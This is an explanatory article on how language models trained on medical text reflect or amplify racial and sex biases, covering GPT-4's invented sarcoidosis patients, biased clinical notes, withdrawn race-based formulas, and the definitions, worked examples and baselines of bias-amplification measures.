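# Bias amplification and bias reflection in language models trained on medical text

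## Medical text and the biases it already contains

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting one word after another. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, including medical text such as journal papers, textbooks, health websites and hospital notes. Medical text contains biases about race and sex, both in how it describes some groups of patients and in how it links groups to diseases. Researchers call it bias reflection when a model links a group to a disease about as strongly as the text does, and bias amplification when the model's link is stronger.

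It can be hard to tell whether a model is reflecting a bias in medical text or amplifying it. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 1,000 times to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of immune cells form in the organs, most often the lungs. The patient was Black in 966 of the descriptions and a Black woman in 810. These counts alone don't show whether GPT-4 copied a pattern in the medical literature or exaggerated it.

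Sarcoidosis does affect Black Americans more, and Black women most of all, a pattern that epidemiologists consistently report, according to the review *Sarcoidosis Epidemiology*. *Epidemiology, Pathogenesis, and Diagnosis of Cardiac Sarcoidosis* gives figures from a US healthcare database for 2010 to 2013: 141.4 cases per 100,000 Black Americans, 49.8 per 100,000 White Americans and 178.5 per 100,000 Black women. But Black Americans made up only about an eighth of the population in those years. A rough calculation from the rates puts them at about a third of American sarcoidosis patients and Black women at about a fifth, with White patients in the majority. GPT-4 described the patient at highest risk rather than the most common patient.

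GPT-4 exaggerated the disease's real distribution in the United States. It is still unclear whether it also exaggerated the pattern in its training text, because Zack and colleagues compared the patients it described only with national figures, and OpenAI has not published that text. If most of the case descriptions in the training text were about Black women, GPT-4 may have reproduced their demographics quite faithfully.

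### How a model learns from text

Training begins with pretraining. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to slightly raise the probability of the word that actually came next. It repeats this across the whole collection of text. The adjustments are meant to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word.

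Suppose a collection contains many passages beginning "The patient with sarcoidosis was a", and 70% continue with "Black" and 30% with "White". A model that gives "Black" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives it 0.97 has an average loss of 1.07, because it predicts the other 30% so poorly. In this ideal case, pretraining favors matching the proportions in the text over exaggerating them.

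Real text rarely repeats the same sentence thousands of times, so a model has to pool what it learns from passages that merely resemble each other. A review that calls sarcoidosis more common in Black women is describing risk, but the sentence may also make the model more likely to invent a Black woman when asked for a patient with the disease. A little direct evidence of this comes from *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote out before producing 20 of its invented patients. The model used phrases such as "more prevalent in" to pick a patient's race or sex and never mentioned actual proportions. The sample is small, and written reasoning may not show what drove the choice.

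Two later steps, post-training and decoding, can shift the probabilities again. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on preferences between answers. Decoding then applies a rule to pick words from the probabilities.

### The medical text a model reads

General models such as GPT-4 read medical papers, textbooks and health websites as a small part of a collection that also takes in news, fiction and online forums. They probably see few hospital notes, since these are confidential. The best-known exception is MIMIC, a collection of records from a Boston hospital, stripped of names and other identifying details, which researchers can get on application. Other models have a narrower diet. Researchers trained PubMedBERT from scratch on the abstracts of biomedical papers, and made ClinicalBERT by training an existing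 model further on MIMIC notes. (Both learn by filling in blanks instead of continuing a text, but the principle is the same.)

A researcher can in principle count the statistical links between patient groups and diseases, descriptions or treatments in a narrow model's training text. A general model's training text is often secret, and its medical stereotypes may not come from medical text. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo, an open general model. When OLMo invented sarcoidosis patients, 98% were female, compared with about 64% of real American patients. The researchers recorded the internal activity that the words "prostate cancer" produced in the model, strengthened it, and inserted it while OLMo was completing sentences about nurses, secretaries and other jobs it had treated as female. The pronoun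 changed from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences. OLMo evidently uses much the same representation of sex for patients and for people in these jobs, so non-medical text could also influence the patients it invents.

A model trained only on clinical text can still be biased. Zack and colleagues cite a model trained on clinical notes that predicted hospital readmission significantly less well for Black patients than for other groups.

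### Who is missing, and who gets the harsh words

Some groups hardly appear in the studies that medical knowledge comes from. *Racial and Ethnic Demographic Reporting in Phase 2 Proton Therapy Clinical Trials* covers 38 trials of a form of radiotherapy for cancer. Only 15 reported their patients' demographics. In those 15, 83.7% of patients were White, and in the trials that reported ethnicity, 2.2% were Hispanic or Latino. White patients were over-represented even compared with the population of the city where each trial took place.

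*ARDS Studies in Critical Care Journals*, a review of research on acute respiratory distress syndrome (a form of lung failure), found that Black patients averaged 19% of participants in the studies that reported them, which is above their share of the US population. But 35 of the reviewed studies gave a figure only for White patients. A model trained on such papers learns little about patients from other groups, even if the studies included them.

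Hospital notes have a different problem, which is how clinicians describe their patients. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 notes from a Chicago medical centre for unfavourable descriptions of the patient, using words such as "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refused". About 8% of patients had at least one in their notes. After adjustment for factors including age, insurance and other illnesses, the odds of having one were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, searched over 13 million notes from a health system in the mid-Atlantic states for a narrower kind of language, words that cast doubt on what the patient reports, such as "claims", "insists" or "poor historian". Such words appeared in only 0.82% of notes, but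 the odds were 1.29 times as high in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients. For Asian patients, the odds were 0.85 times those for White patients. The two studies used different word lists, so the gap between 2.54 and 1.29 is weak evidence of which hospitals are more biased.

It is harder to say how much of this is prejudice. Sun and colleagues caution that "noncompliant" can describe a patient who cannot afford the treatment or does not trust the hospital. Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, found that patients with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain, had 2.46 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with other Black patients, but about the same odds as patients with opioid use disorder. They suggest that opioid use may matter more than race here. Whatever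 the reason, the group and the negative descriptors appear together in the notes a model is trained on.

Copying between notes can also repeat biased language in the training data, so one doctor's description of a patient as "noncompliant" can appear many times. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which staff typed only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes by hand and imported most of the rest from earlier documentation.

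### Formulas that medicine is withdrawing

Medical text also contains errors that were once official. Doctors use the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), calculated from a blood test, to judge how well the kidneys filter blood. For years, laboratories raised the result if the patient was Black. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied it by 1.159, so a blood test that gave a White patient an eGFR of 18 gave a Black patient of the same age and sex 20.9. In the United States, an adult can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at an eGFR of 20 or below, so only the White patient would qualify.

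Formulas of this kind treat race as a biological quantity, but KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from a US health policy research organisation, describes it as a socio-political category that has no biological basis and matches genetic ancestry poorly. Medical teaching has often blurred this difference. *Misrepresenting Race* examined more than 880 lectures at one medical school and identified five ways in which educators misrepresented race. Paediatricians used a calculation that assumed Black children had a lower risk of urinary tract infection than White children.

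Medicine has been taking these formulas back, unevenly:

- **Kidneys.** The US Department of Veterans Affairs told all its laboratories to use a race-free eGFR by April 2022, and most reported that they had, according to the American Medical Association's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging the country to adopt the race-free estimate for decisions about medication.
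- **Children.** The American Academy of Pediatrics called for an end to race-based medicine in 2022 and has since revised many guidelines, among them the urinary infection calculation, as the Children's Hospital Association's *Eliminating Race-Based Medicine* (2024) recounts.
- **Heart disease.** The national risk calculator kept its race factor but made it optional, by KFF's account.
- **Local coalitions.** Health organisations around Philadelphia set out in 2023 to remove race from 15 common tools. In New York, the NYC Health Department reports that a similar coalition removed it from one of three priority formulas across seven health systems.

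By November 2026, a growing number of specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). However, withdrawn formulas remain in old papers and web pages long after clinics stop using them, and a model can learn them from that text.

### When writers bother to mention race

A subtler skew comes from what writers leave out. Exam questions usually give a patient's age and sex but seldom mention race. *The impact of ethnicity information in single best answer questions* cites an audit of 3,566 questions from three medical schools in Australia and Europe. Of the questions that presented a patient, 94% gave the sex, 89% the age and 7.2% the ethnicity.

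When race does appear, it tends to serve a purpose. *Race, Ethnicity, and Immigration Status in a Medical Licensing Educational Resource* (Cerdeña, Jaswaney and Plaisime, 2021) examined 3,537 practice questions for the US medical licensing examination and found 123 that mentioned race, ethnicity, nationality or immigration status. In 55 of these, the detail was a clue to the right answer. When it had no bearing on the answer, the patient was White 72.7% of the time. In one question, doctors suspect sarcoidosis in a Black patient and prescribe steroids, which worsen the fungal infection he really has. The question writers meant this as a trap, and it works only because students have already learned to associate sarcoidosis with Black patients.

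Case reports also record race inconsistently. Those in dermatology journals, for example, mostly omit it. If writers mention race mainly when it points to a diagnosis, the word "Black" appears near the names of a few diseases, while most ordinary patients have no stated race. The missing information also makes it harder to count patients by race.

### Text, model and world

The sarcoidosis question can now be put more exactly, as three comparisons:

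- **Text against world:** how far medical writing departs from real patients.
- **Model against text:** how far the model departs from the writing it learned from.
- **Model against world:** how far the model departs from real patients, whatever the cause.

Zack and colleagues found that 97% of the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 generated were Black, against roughly a third in reality. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the training text and how much the model added. The model would have added almost nothing if 95% of the sarcoidosis patients in its training text were Black, but nearly all of the gap if the share was 40%. The real share also depends on the country. In a British sarcoidosis registry, *Exploring gender and ethnic disparities in sarcoidosis* counted 55.4% of patients as White and 14.2% as non-White.

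The baseline is whatever a researcher compares the model with. Reflection means that the model shows an association in the same direction as the baseline and at about the same strength. Amplification means that the association is in the same direction but stronger, attenuation that it is in the same direction but weaker, and reversal that it is in the opposite direction. Each term needs a stated baseline, because the same result can be classified differently against different baselines. For example, if 99% of the patients in the text had been Black, GPT-4's 97% would be a slight attenuation relative to the text but a large amplification relative to the real world.

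GPT-4 offers a possible case of reversal, in which a model's bias is the opposite of the bias in medical text. When asked to rate on a five-point scale whether a patient was exaggerating their pain, it gave White men an average of 3.84, Black men 2.76 and Black women 2.24. In the notes from Beach and colleagues' hospitals, clinicians cast doubt more often on Black patients. However, those notes cover far more than pain, and GPT-4 may never have been trained on anything like them. Post-training might have overcorrected a bias, or GPT-4's training text might already have had the opposite bias from the notes.

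Much of the research measures only disparities, which are differences between groups that have not been compared with a baseline. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies, 22 of which found bias, defined as systematic variation in a model's output with characteristics such as sex or race. Such a disparity can be worrying in itself, but it cannot show whether the model copied a bias in its training text or exaggerated it.

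Whether a model reflects or amplifies the bias in its training text affects how developers can fix it. If it reflects the bias, they could curate the text, label withdrawn formulas, or add text about patients who are missing from it. If it amplifies the bias, cleaner text may help less than changing how they train the model or how its output words are selected. Developers may also decide to correct a model that reflects its text accurately, because the text itself is wrong.

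The source of a bias also affects who is responsible for it. Clinicians who wrote biased hospital notes share responsibility with the developers who chose to train on them, whereas a bias that first appears in training is much more the developers' responsibility. American law may make the source more important. Under a disparate-impact test, a practice can count as discrimination because it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended that. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule by which the US health department drops that test under Title VI, the civil rights provision that covers federally funded programmes. A patient who suspects a hospital's model of discrimination may then need to show more than unequal results, and the source of the bias could become part of the argument.

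## How amplification is defined and calculated

The usual way to calculate bias amplification comes from research on image recognition, but it also works for diseases in patient records. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained models to label photographs with the objects or activities in them and the gender of the person shown. They then checked whether those labels were more strongly associated with men or women in the models' predictions than in the training photographs.

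### Men and keyboards

In COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, men made up 70% of the people in training images that contained a keyboard. When the trained model labeled new photographs, men made up 83% of the people it predicted alongside keyboards. Both figures come from a later analysis, *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021). The amplification for keyboards is the difference between the two shares, 0.13.

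Zhao and colleagues average such differences over all the labels. They count a group only where it has more than an equal share of a label's training examples, which means more than half when there are two groups. Wang and Russakovsky call the result BiasAmp-MALS, after the initials of the earlier paper's title. In symbols:

BiasAmp-MALS = (1/T) × Σ [ P(ĝ | t̂) − P(g | t) ], summed over pairs with P(g | t) > 1/G

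Here t is a label, or "task", such as keyboard, and g is a group, such as men. T and G are the numbers of labels and groups. P(g | t) is the share of group g among the training examples with label t, and the hats mark the model's predictions. The formula can be calculated without correct answers for the new photographs, as long as they resemble the training ones.

The average was 0.036 for objects in COCO and 0.050 for activities in a second collection, imSitu. About two thirds of the objects showed amplification, but fewer than half of the activities did. Amplification was stronger for labels that already leaned heavily towards one gender in the training data. Where that gender's share was above 0.7, the average was 0.081 for objects and 0.072 for activities.

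### What the 2017 measure misses

Wang and Russakovsky found three faults in BiasAmp-MALS. One is that it leaves out any group with less than an equal share of a label. Their example can be adapted to patients. Suppose 40 of 50 people in one group have a disease, 10 of 50 in a second and 20 of 30 in a third. A model diagnoses the first group perfectly, but diagnoses no one in the second and everyone in the third. The first group still accounts for 40 of the 70 diagnoses, as in the data, so the score is zero.

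The measure also does not adjust for group size. COCO contains about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the photographs with ovens, so the formula counts ovens as a male object, although that is well below men's share of the dataset. The model predicted fewer men with ovens, which strengthened the link between ovens and women, but its score for ovens was −0.10, indicating reduced bias.

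The same fault would be serious for sarcoidosis, which has a higher rate among Black Americans although most American patients are White. If the calculation used only those two groups and took real patients as the baseline, BiasAmp-MALS would associate sarcoidosis with White patients. GPT-4 would then get a large negative score, as if it had weakened the link between the disease and Black patients, even though nearly all the patients it invented were Black.

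Last, the formula merges two different errors. The keyboard result could mean that the model wrongly predicted keyboards in photographs of men, or that it wrongly predicted men in photographs of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two separately. The model predicted keyboards in 0.20% of photographs of men, when the true figure was 0.32%, and predicted men in 78% of photographs of keyboards, when the true figure was 70%. The amplification came from how the model recognized gender, so work on its keyboard detection would not have fixed it.

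### Two directions

Their replacement, directional bias amplification, gives one score for each kind of error:

BiasAmp→ = 1/(G × T) × Σ s(g, t) × Δ(g, t)

The sign s(g, t) is +1 if the group and the label occur together more often than chance would predict from how common each is, that is, if P(g, t) > P(g) × P(t). Otherwise it is −1. So when a group has a label less often than expected, a further fall counts as amplification. The difference Δ depends on the direction:

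- Group to task: Δ(g, t) = P(t̂ | g) − P(t | g)
- Task to group: Δ(g, t) = P(ĝ | t) − P(g | t)

In medicine, group-to-task amplification occurs when a patient's sex or race influences a model's diagnosis. For example, a model given a patient's notes may diagnose a disease more readily because the patient is a woman. Task-to-group amplification occurs when the disease influences the sex or race a model assigns to an invented patient, as in GPT-4's descriptions of sarcoidosis patients. If a diagnostic tool already has the patient's sex on file, it doesn't need to predict it, so only the group-to-task score applies. The task-to-group score matters for a program that writes teaching cases, which has to assign each patient a sex and a race.

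### A worked example with 2,000 patients

Suppose a set of records covers 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 90 of the women and 10 of the men have a disease. A model reads the records and diagnoses 120 women and 5 men with it.

The disease is more common in women than chance would predict, so s is +1 for women and −1 for men. The model's diagnosis rate for women is 0.120 against a true rate of 0.090, a difference of 0.030. For men it is 0.005 against 0.010, a difference of −0.005, which becomes +0.005 when multiplied by s. With two groups and one disease, the group-to-task score is (0.030 + 0.005) / 2 = 0.0175.

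Now someone asks the model to invent 100 patients with the disease, and it makes 98 of them women. Women's share is 0.98 against 0.90 in the records, and men's is 0.02 against 0.10. The task-to-group score is (0.08 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.08. Other outputs give the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Diagnosed (women, men) | Group-to-task score | Women among 100 invented patients | Task-to-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
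| Amplification | 120, 5 | 0.0175 | 98 | 0.08 |
| Reflection | 90, 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Attenuation | 70, 20 | −0.015 | 70 | −0.20 |
| Reversal | 30, 60 | −0.055 | 30 | −0.60 |

A negative score can mean either attenuation or reversal, and the original rates are needed to tell which. If the model diagnosed 50 women and 50 men, the association would be gone and the score would be −0.04, so any lower score in this example is a reversal. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the directional measure to the automated marking of school tests, notes the same ambiguity. Terms also vary between papers. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) uses "amplification" for cases where the model's difference is in the opposite direction from the text's, which is reversal under the definitions used here.

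The group-to-task score depends on the gap between the groups in percentage points. In the records the gap is 8 points (9% of women, 1% of men), and in the model's diagnoses it is 11.5. If the model instead diagnosed 45 women and 5 men, women would still be 90% of the diagnosed patients, so BiasAmp-MALS would be zero. But the gap would shrink to 4 points, and the group-to-task score would be −0.02. A researcher might prefer BiasAmp-MALS for studying the sex makeup of the diagnosed patients and the group-to-task score for studying each person's chance of a diagnosis.

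Neither score shows whether the model diagnosed the right people. The 120 diagnosed women could be all 90 with the disease plus 30 healthy ones, or 60 with the disease plus 60 healthy ones, with 30 sick women missed. The score is 0.0175 in both cases. *BRIDGE the Gap* splits the change in each group's rate into false positives minus false negatives, and reporting both would be useful in a medical study.

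Wang and Russakovsky warn against comparing scores across directions or datasets, so 0.08 and 0.0175 are not evidence that the model is more biased when it invents patients than when it diagnoses them. The group-to-task score is smaller for rarer diseases. If the disease were ten times rarer and the model exaggerated in the same proportions, the score would fall from 0.0175 to 0.00175.

The strength of the original bias also limits how much a model can amplify it. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built image datasets in which they could set the strength of the bias exactly. Models amplified intermediate biases but could not amplify a complete one, because it was already at its maximum. If 97% of the sarcoidosis patients in a model's training text were Black, the model could raise that share by at most 3 percentage points.

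Finally, amplification scores are noisy. Wang and Russakovsky trained the same models several times from different random starting points and got similar accuracy but quite different amplification. They recommend reporting confidence intervals, which were missing from 25 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed.

### How much of it is the threshold?

An image model gives each possible label a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that number into a yes or a no. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that Zhao and colleagues' COCO model predicted men in 75.6% of photographs, although the true figure was 71.2%. They adjusted the threshold for gender until the model predicted men at about the right overall rate, without retraining it or changing what it had learned about objects such as keyboards. On the test photographs, BiasAmp-MALS fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The original paper's remedy, which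 kept the gender ratio for each label close to that of the training data, had reduced the score only to 0.021.

One badly placed threshold could have produced nearly all the average amplification in a founding result of the field. This was a single model, and large errors in opposite directions can average out to near zero. Still, this possibility is a good reason to distrust any amplification score based only on yes-or-no outputs.

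The 2,000 patients show how a threshold can do this. A model that has learned the true rates perfectly but has no other information about the patients would give every woman a 9% risk and every man 1%. These probabilities reflect the records exactly. With a threshold of 5%, the model diagnoses all 1,000 women and no men, which greatly amplifies the association and raises the group-to-task score to 0.46. With a threshold of 50%, it diagnoses nobody, so the association disappears and the score is −0.04.

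Real models have more evidence to use, but weak evidence has a similar effect. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) studied a simpler kind of amplification, in which a model predicts the more common of two labels too often. They proved that, for a standard type of data, even the most accurate possible classifier does this when the evidence separates the labels poorly. In a diabetes dataset where the more common label covered 66% of cases, their classifier gave it to about 74%. Removing this kind of amplification makes the model less accurate. They also found a second kind, which arises because training on too few examples gives weak clues too much weight. Developers can remove this kind without reducing accuracy.

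In Hall and colleagues' experiments, amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the right answer. This is a concern in medicine because a patient's sex is often stated in the first line of a note, while the diagnosis may be hard to work out.

Evidence from medical imaging suggests that thresholds affect disparities between groups, though it does not measure amplification. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. They found no statistically significant difference between race groups in how well any model ranked X-rays with a finding above those without. But at a single threshold shared by all patients, false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. They did not compare these gaps with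 gaps in the training labels, so it is unclear whether the models amplified the label gaps.

The way a language model chooses words can affect whether it amplifies bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a toy example with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always picks the more likely label outputs only "nurse", while a model that picks labels at random in the original proportions keeps nurses at two thirds.

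A researcher needs to look at a model's probabilities as well as its final answers to show that it has learned a stronger association than its training text contains. Whether the training or the threshold caused the error matters less to a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis.

### Later measures

All these scores depend on which features of the data someone has labeled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced COCO so that each object appeared about equally often with men and women, which left no bias to amplify by the earlier measures. They then measured what they called leakage. They trained one "attacker" model to guess a person's gender from the correct object labels alone, after adding enough random errors to make the labels as inaccurate as the image model's output. They trained another attacker to guess gender from the image model's output.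 The first was right 52.85% of the time, close to chance, and the second 63.22%. The difference, about 10 points, was as large as before balancing.

The researchers suspect that models pick up unlabeled clues. For example, children might appear more often both in photographs of women and in photographs of cooking. Clinical notes are full of unlabeled details that could have the same effect. However, the second attacker received the image model's raw numerical scores, while the first received only yes-or-no labels. Scores contain more information than labels, so some of the 10 points may come from the difference in format.

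Measuring one label at a time can also miss bias in combinations of labels. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) gives an example from imSitu, where the activity "unloading" and the location "indoors" each skew male but together skew female, because the women are unloading laundry and dishes. Similarly, chest pain and anxiety might each be balanced between the sexes in a set of notes while patients with both are mostly women. The paper's measure covers every combination of labels. It also uses absolute values, because positive and negative scores can cancel. In one test, scores of 0.61 for one label and −0.60 for another averaged to almost zero.

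Taking absolute values makes attenuation look the same as amplification, a criticism that Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) make in *DPA*. They propose a measure that keeps the sign, separates the two directions and works on balanced data. It compares how well a classifier can predict the label from the group, or the group from the label, in the data and in the model's output. But they concede that it doesn't suit every case. If 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants get a job, both groups have a 25% success rate. The directional measure finds no bias in these data, but their measure does because the raw counts are unequal. Most people don't have any given disease, just as most applicants don't get the job, so the directional measure is probably the better choice for diagnosis.

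Free text is also harder to measure because word counts ignore meaning. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, note that "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball" contain the same gender word and the same object. Clinical notes contain many such negations, as in "denies chest pain". In their measure for image captions, Nair et al. hide the gender words and test how well a classifier can guess the gender from the rest of the sentence. They call a difference amplification only if the model was trained on the captions used for comparison.

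### Distance from parity

For generated output, some researchers use a simpler formula. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. They defined bias as distance from an even split between men and women:

Amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

One study of image generators calculates bias amplification for an occupation as |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. This measures how much further the generated pictures are from an even gender split. Women made up 25% of the engineers in training pictures and 10% in generated ones, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points, though most of this was due to the choice of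 training pictures used for comparison.

For the invented patients in the worked example, the formula gives 48 − 40 = 8 points, which matches the directional score. But it cannot show when a bias has reversed. If the model made only 10 of the 100 patients women, the result would be 40 − 40 = 0, the same as if it had reproduced the training proportions exactly. Seshadri and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding occupations that skew toward one gender in the training data and the other in the output.

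An even split is also an odd reference point for race. Black patients make up less than half of real American sarcoidosis patients but more than half of those GPT-4 describes. Under the rule for changes of direction, a researcher who used real patients as the baseline would have to exclude this example, even though it is one of the clearest exaggerations in the medical literature.

### A faithful copy of an unjust record

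Every measure of amplification treats the association in the data as correct. This helps when the data are right. In the worked example, a perfectly accurate model scores zero, whereas requiring equal diagnosis rates for women and men would force it to make mistakes. But as Hall and colleagues stress, a score of zero doesn't mean a model is unbiased.

Wang and Russakovsky give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. It showed almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, yet its false-positive rates differed widely between the two racial groups they compared. They add that such a model could be unfair because it stays close to its data, since arrest records reflect past discrimination.

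Medical records can be wrong in the same way. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 men have the disease, but doctors think of it as a women's illness and have recorded only 10 of them. A model that diagnoses 90 women and 10 men scores zero and leaves 30 sick men undiagnosed. A model that diagnoses 90 women and all 40 men scores −0.015. If the researcher uses absolute values, so that zero is the best score, the model that found all the sick men ranks below the one that repeated the doctors' mistake.

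## What the model's output should be compared with

Every amplification score compares a model's output with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a language model invents patients with high blood pressure and makes 42% of them men. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), a study of Chinese models, gives 42% as the real share in China, so by that baseline the model is accurate. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the share in the United States at 52%. Compared with that figure, the model produces too few men and shows a female majority where the real majority is slightly male.

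Besides choosing a country, researchers choose whether to compare a model's output with its training text, real prevalence, a source document, clinicians' decisions or a clinical guideline.

### Training text

Comparing a model's output with its training text is the only way to tell whether the model strengthened an association it learned. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that this comparison requires no view about what would be fair. It therefore can't show that the association was fair or true.

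For most commercial models, outsiders can't compare the output with the training text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, mainly training data and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of those 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM earned all 34, so companies can choose to disclose this information. Companies that let people download a model don't necessarily show them its training text. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba offer downloadable models but averaged only 30 out of 100 on the whole index.

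Researchers therefore turn to models with public training data, such as OLMo or the family introduced in *Pythia* (2023). *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares OLMo's output on 220 occupations with two baselines, the training text and US labor statistics. Women appeared less often in the text than in the real workforce, and less often still in the pretrained model's output. A version with further training on example answers mentioned women much more often than the text did, which brought it closer to the real workforce. A researcher would need both baselines to see that this version had drifted from its data and also become more accurate.

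### Which part of the training data?

A researcher who has the training data still has to decide which passages to count. The clearest demonstration is a study of images, in which Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 62 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named it and generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". A classifier labeled each face as male or female, and the researchers dropped any picture labeled with confidence below 90%. For version 1.4 of the model, the gender imbalance was amplified by an average of 12.57 points between the training pictures and the generated ones.

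But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did, and they did so unevenly. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones, presumably because a female mechanic seemed worth remarking on. Among engineers, women made up 40% of those whose captions stated a gender and 10% of those whose captions did not. The model made 10% of its engineers women, which is well below the 25% in the training pictures as a whole but matches the share in pictures whose captions, like the prompts, left gender out.

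Wording differed in other ways too. A "president" in the captions was often the head of a company or a club, whereas the model usually drew a head of state. So Seshadri and colleagues also used a measure of text similarity to pick the 500 captions closest to each prompt. Apparent amplification fell with each adjustment, in both versions of the model they tested:

| Training pictures used as the baseline | Version 1.4 (points) | Version 1.5 (points) |
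|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions that state no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Only captions similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions that state no gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The final test used the training captions themselves as prompts, which removed the mismatch altogether. Amplification in version 1.4 dropped to 0.68 points. This test slightly understates amplification, because most captions state the gender and the model nearly always follows them. For captions that left gender out, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

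About two thirds of the original 12.57 points therefore came from comparing unlike descriptions. The remaining 4.35 may be real amplification, or the matching may have missed something. This remainder was 1.11 points when the prompt began "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 when it began "A portrait photo of". Some of the bias could also have come from CLIP, another model whose training data are secret, because Stable Diffusion uses a component of it to process prompts.

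This changes the explanation of the bias, but someone who asks for a picture of an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten.

### The same problem in case reports

Medical writing could mislead a researcher in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of the patients with some disease are Black, and that journals publish 400 case reports about Black patients and 600 about others. The patient's race is mentioned in 90% of the reports about Black patients and 20% of the rest. Of the 480 reports that mention race, 360 are about Black patients and 120 are about others, so 75% are about Black patients.

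A researcher now asks a model trained on these reports to invent patients and give their race, and 75% of them are Black. The verdict depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Black patients in baseline | Black patients in output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 40% | 75% | Amplification, by 35 points |
| All 1,000 published cases | 40% | 75% | Amplification, by 35 points |
| The 480 reports that state race | 75% | 75% | Reflection |

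The request was for a patient with a stated race, so the reports that state race are the closest match. Compared with those reports, the model has added no exaggeration. The exaggeration came from authors mentioning race for some patients and not for others. These rates are made up, but such selective mention does happen. The licensing questions that Cerdeña and colleagues examined mentioned non-White identities much more often than White ones.

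The problem is harder to fix in text than in images. Seshadri and colleagues could look at the picture when a caption left out gender, but when a case report leaves out race, there is usually nothing else to check. A researcher who counts the words "Black" and "White" near the name of the disease will get 75% without realizing that the count leaves out 520 patients.

Selective mention can also distort the count in the opposite direction. Writers of image captions tended to state gender for the less typical group, which made the training data look more balanced than they were and the model look worse. Medical writers probably do this too. An author is more likely to state a breast cancer patient's gender if the patient is a man, so a word count would exaggerate men's share. If the two rates in the invented example were swapped, authors would state race in 20% of the reports about Black patients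 and 90% of the others. Only 80 of the 620 reports that state race, or 13%, would then concern Black patients, and a model that copied those reports faithfully would under-represent Black patients by 27 points.

### Real prevalence

Studies of commercial models mostly compare the model's output with real prevalence, since this requires only the output and published statistics. The comparison can show that a model misrepresents who gets a disease, which is what matters to a student learning from its cases, but it can't show where the error came from.

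The figure to compare with the model's output is each group's share of the patients, which can be very different from the disease rate within each group, as with sarcoidosis. Docking and colleagues give the example of a model that makes 60% of its HIV patients Black when representative US studies report 40%, a misrepresentation of +20 points. Researchers disagree about how large a gap should count. Docking and colleagues treat more than 20 points as significant, while Huang and colleagues draw the line at 10, so a 15-point gap would count as bias only in the second study.

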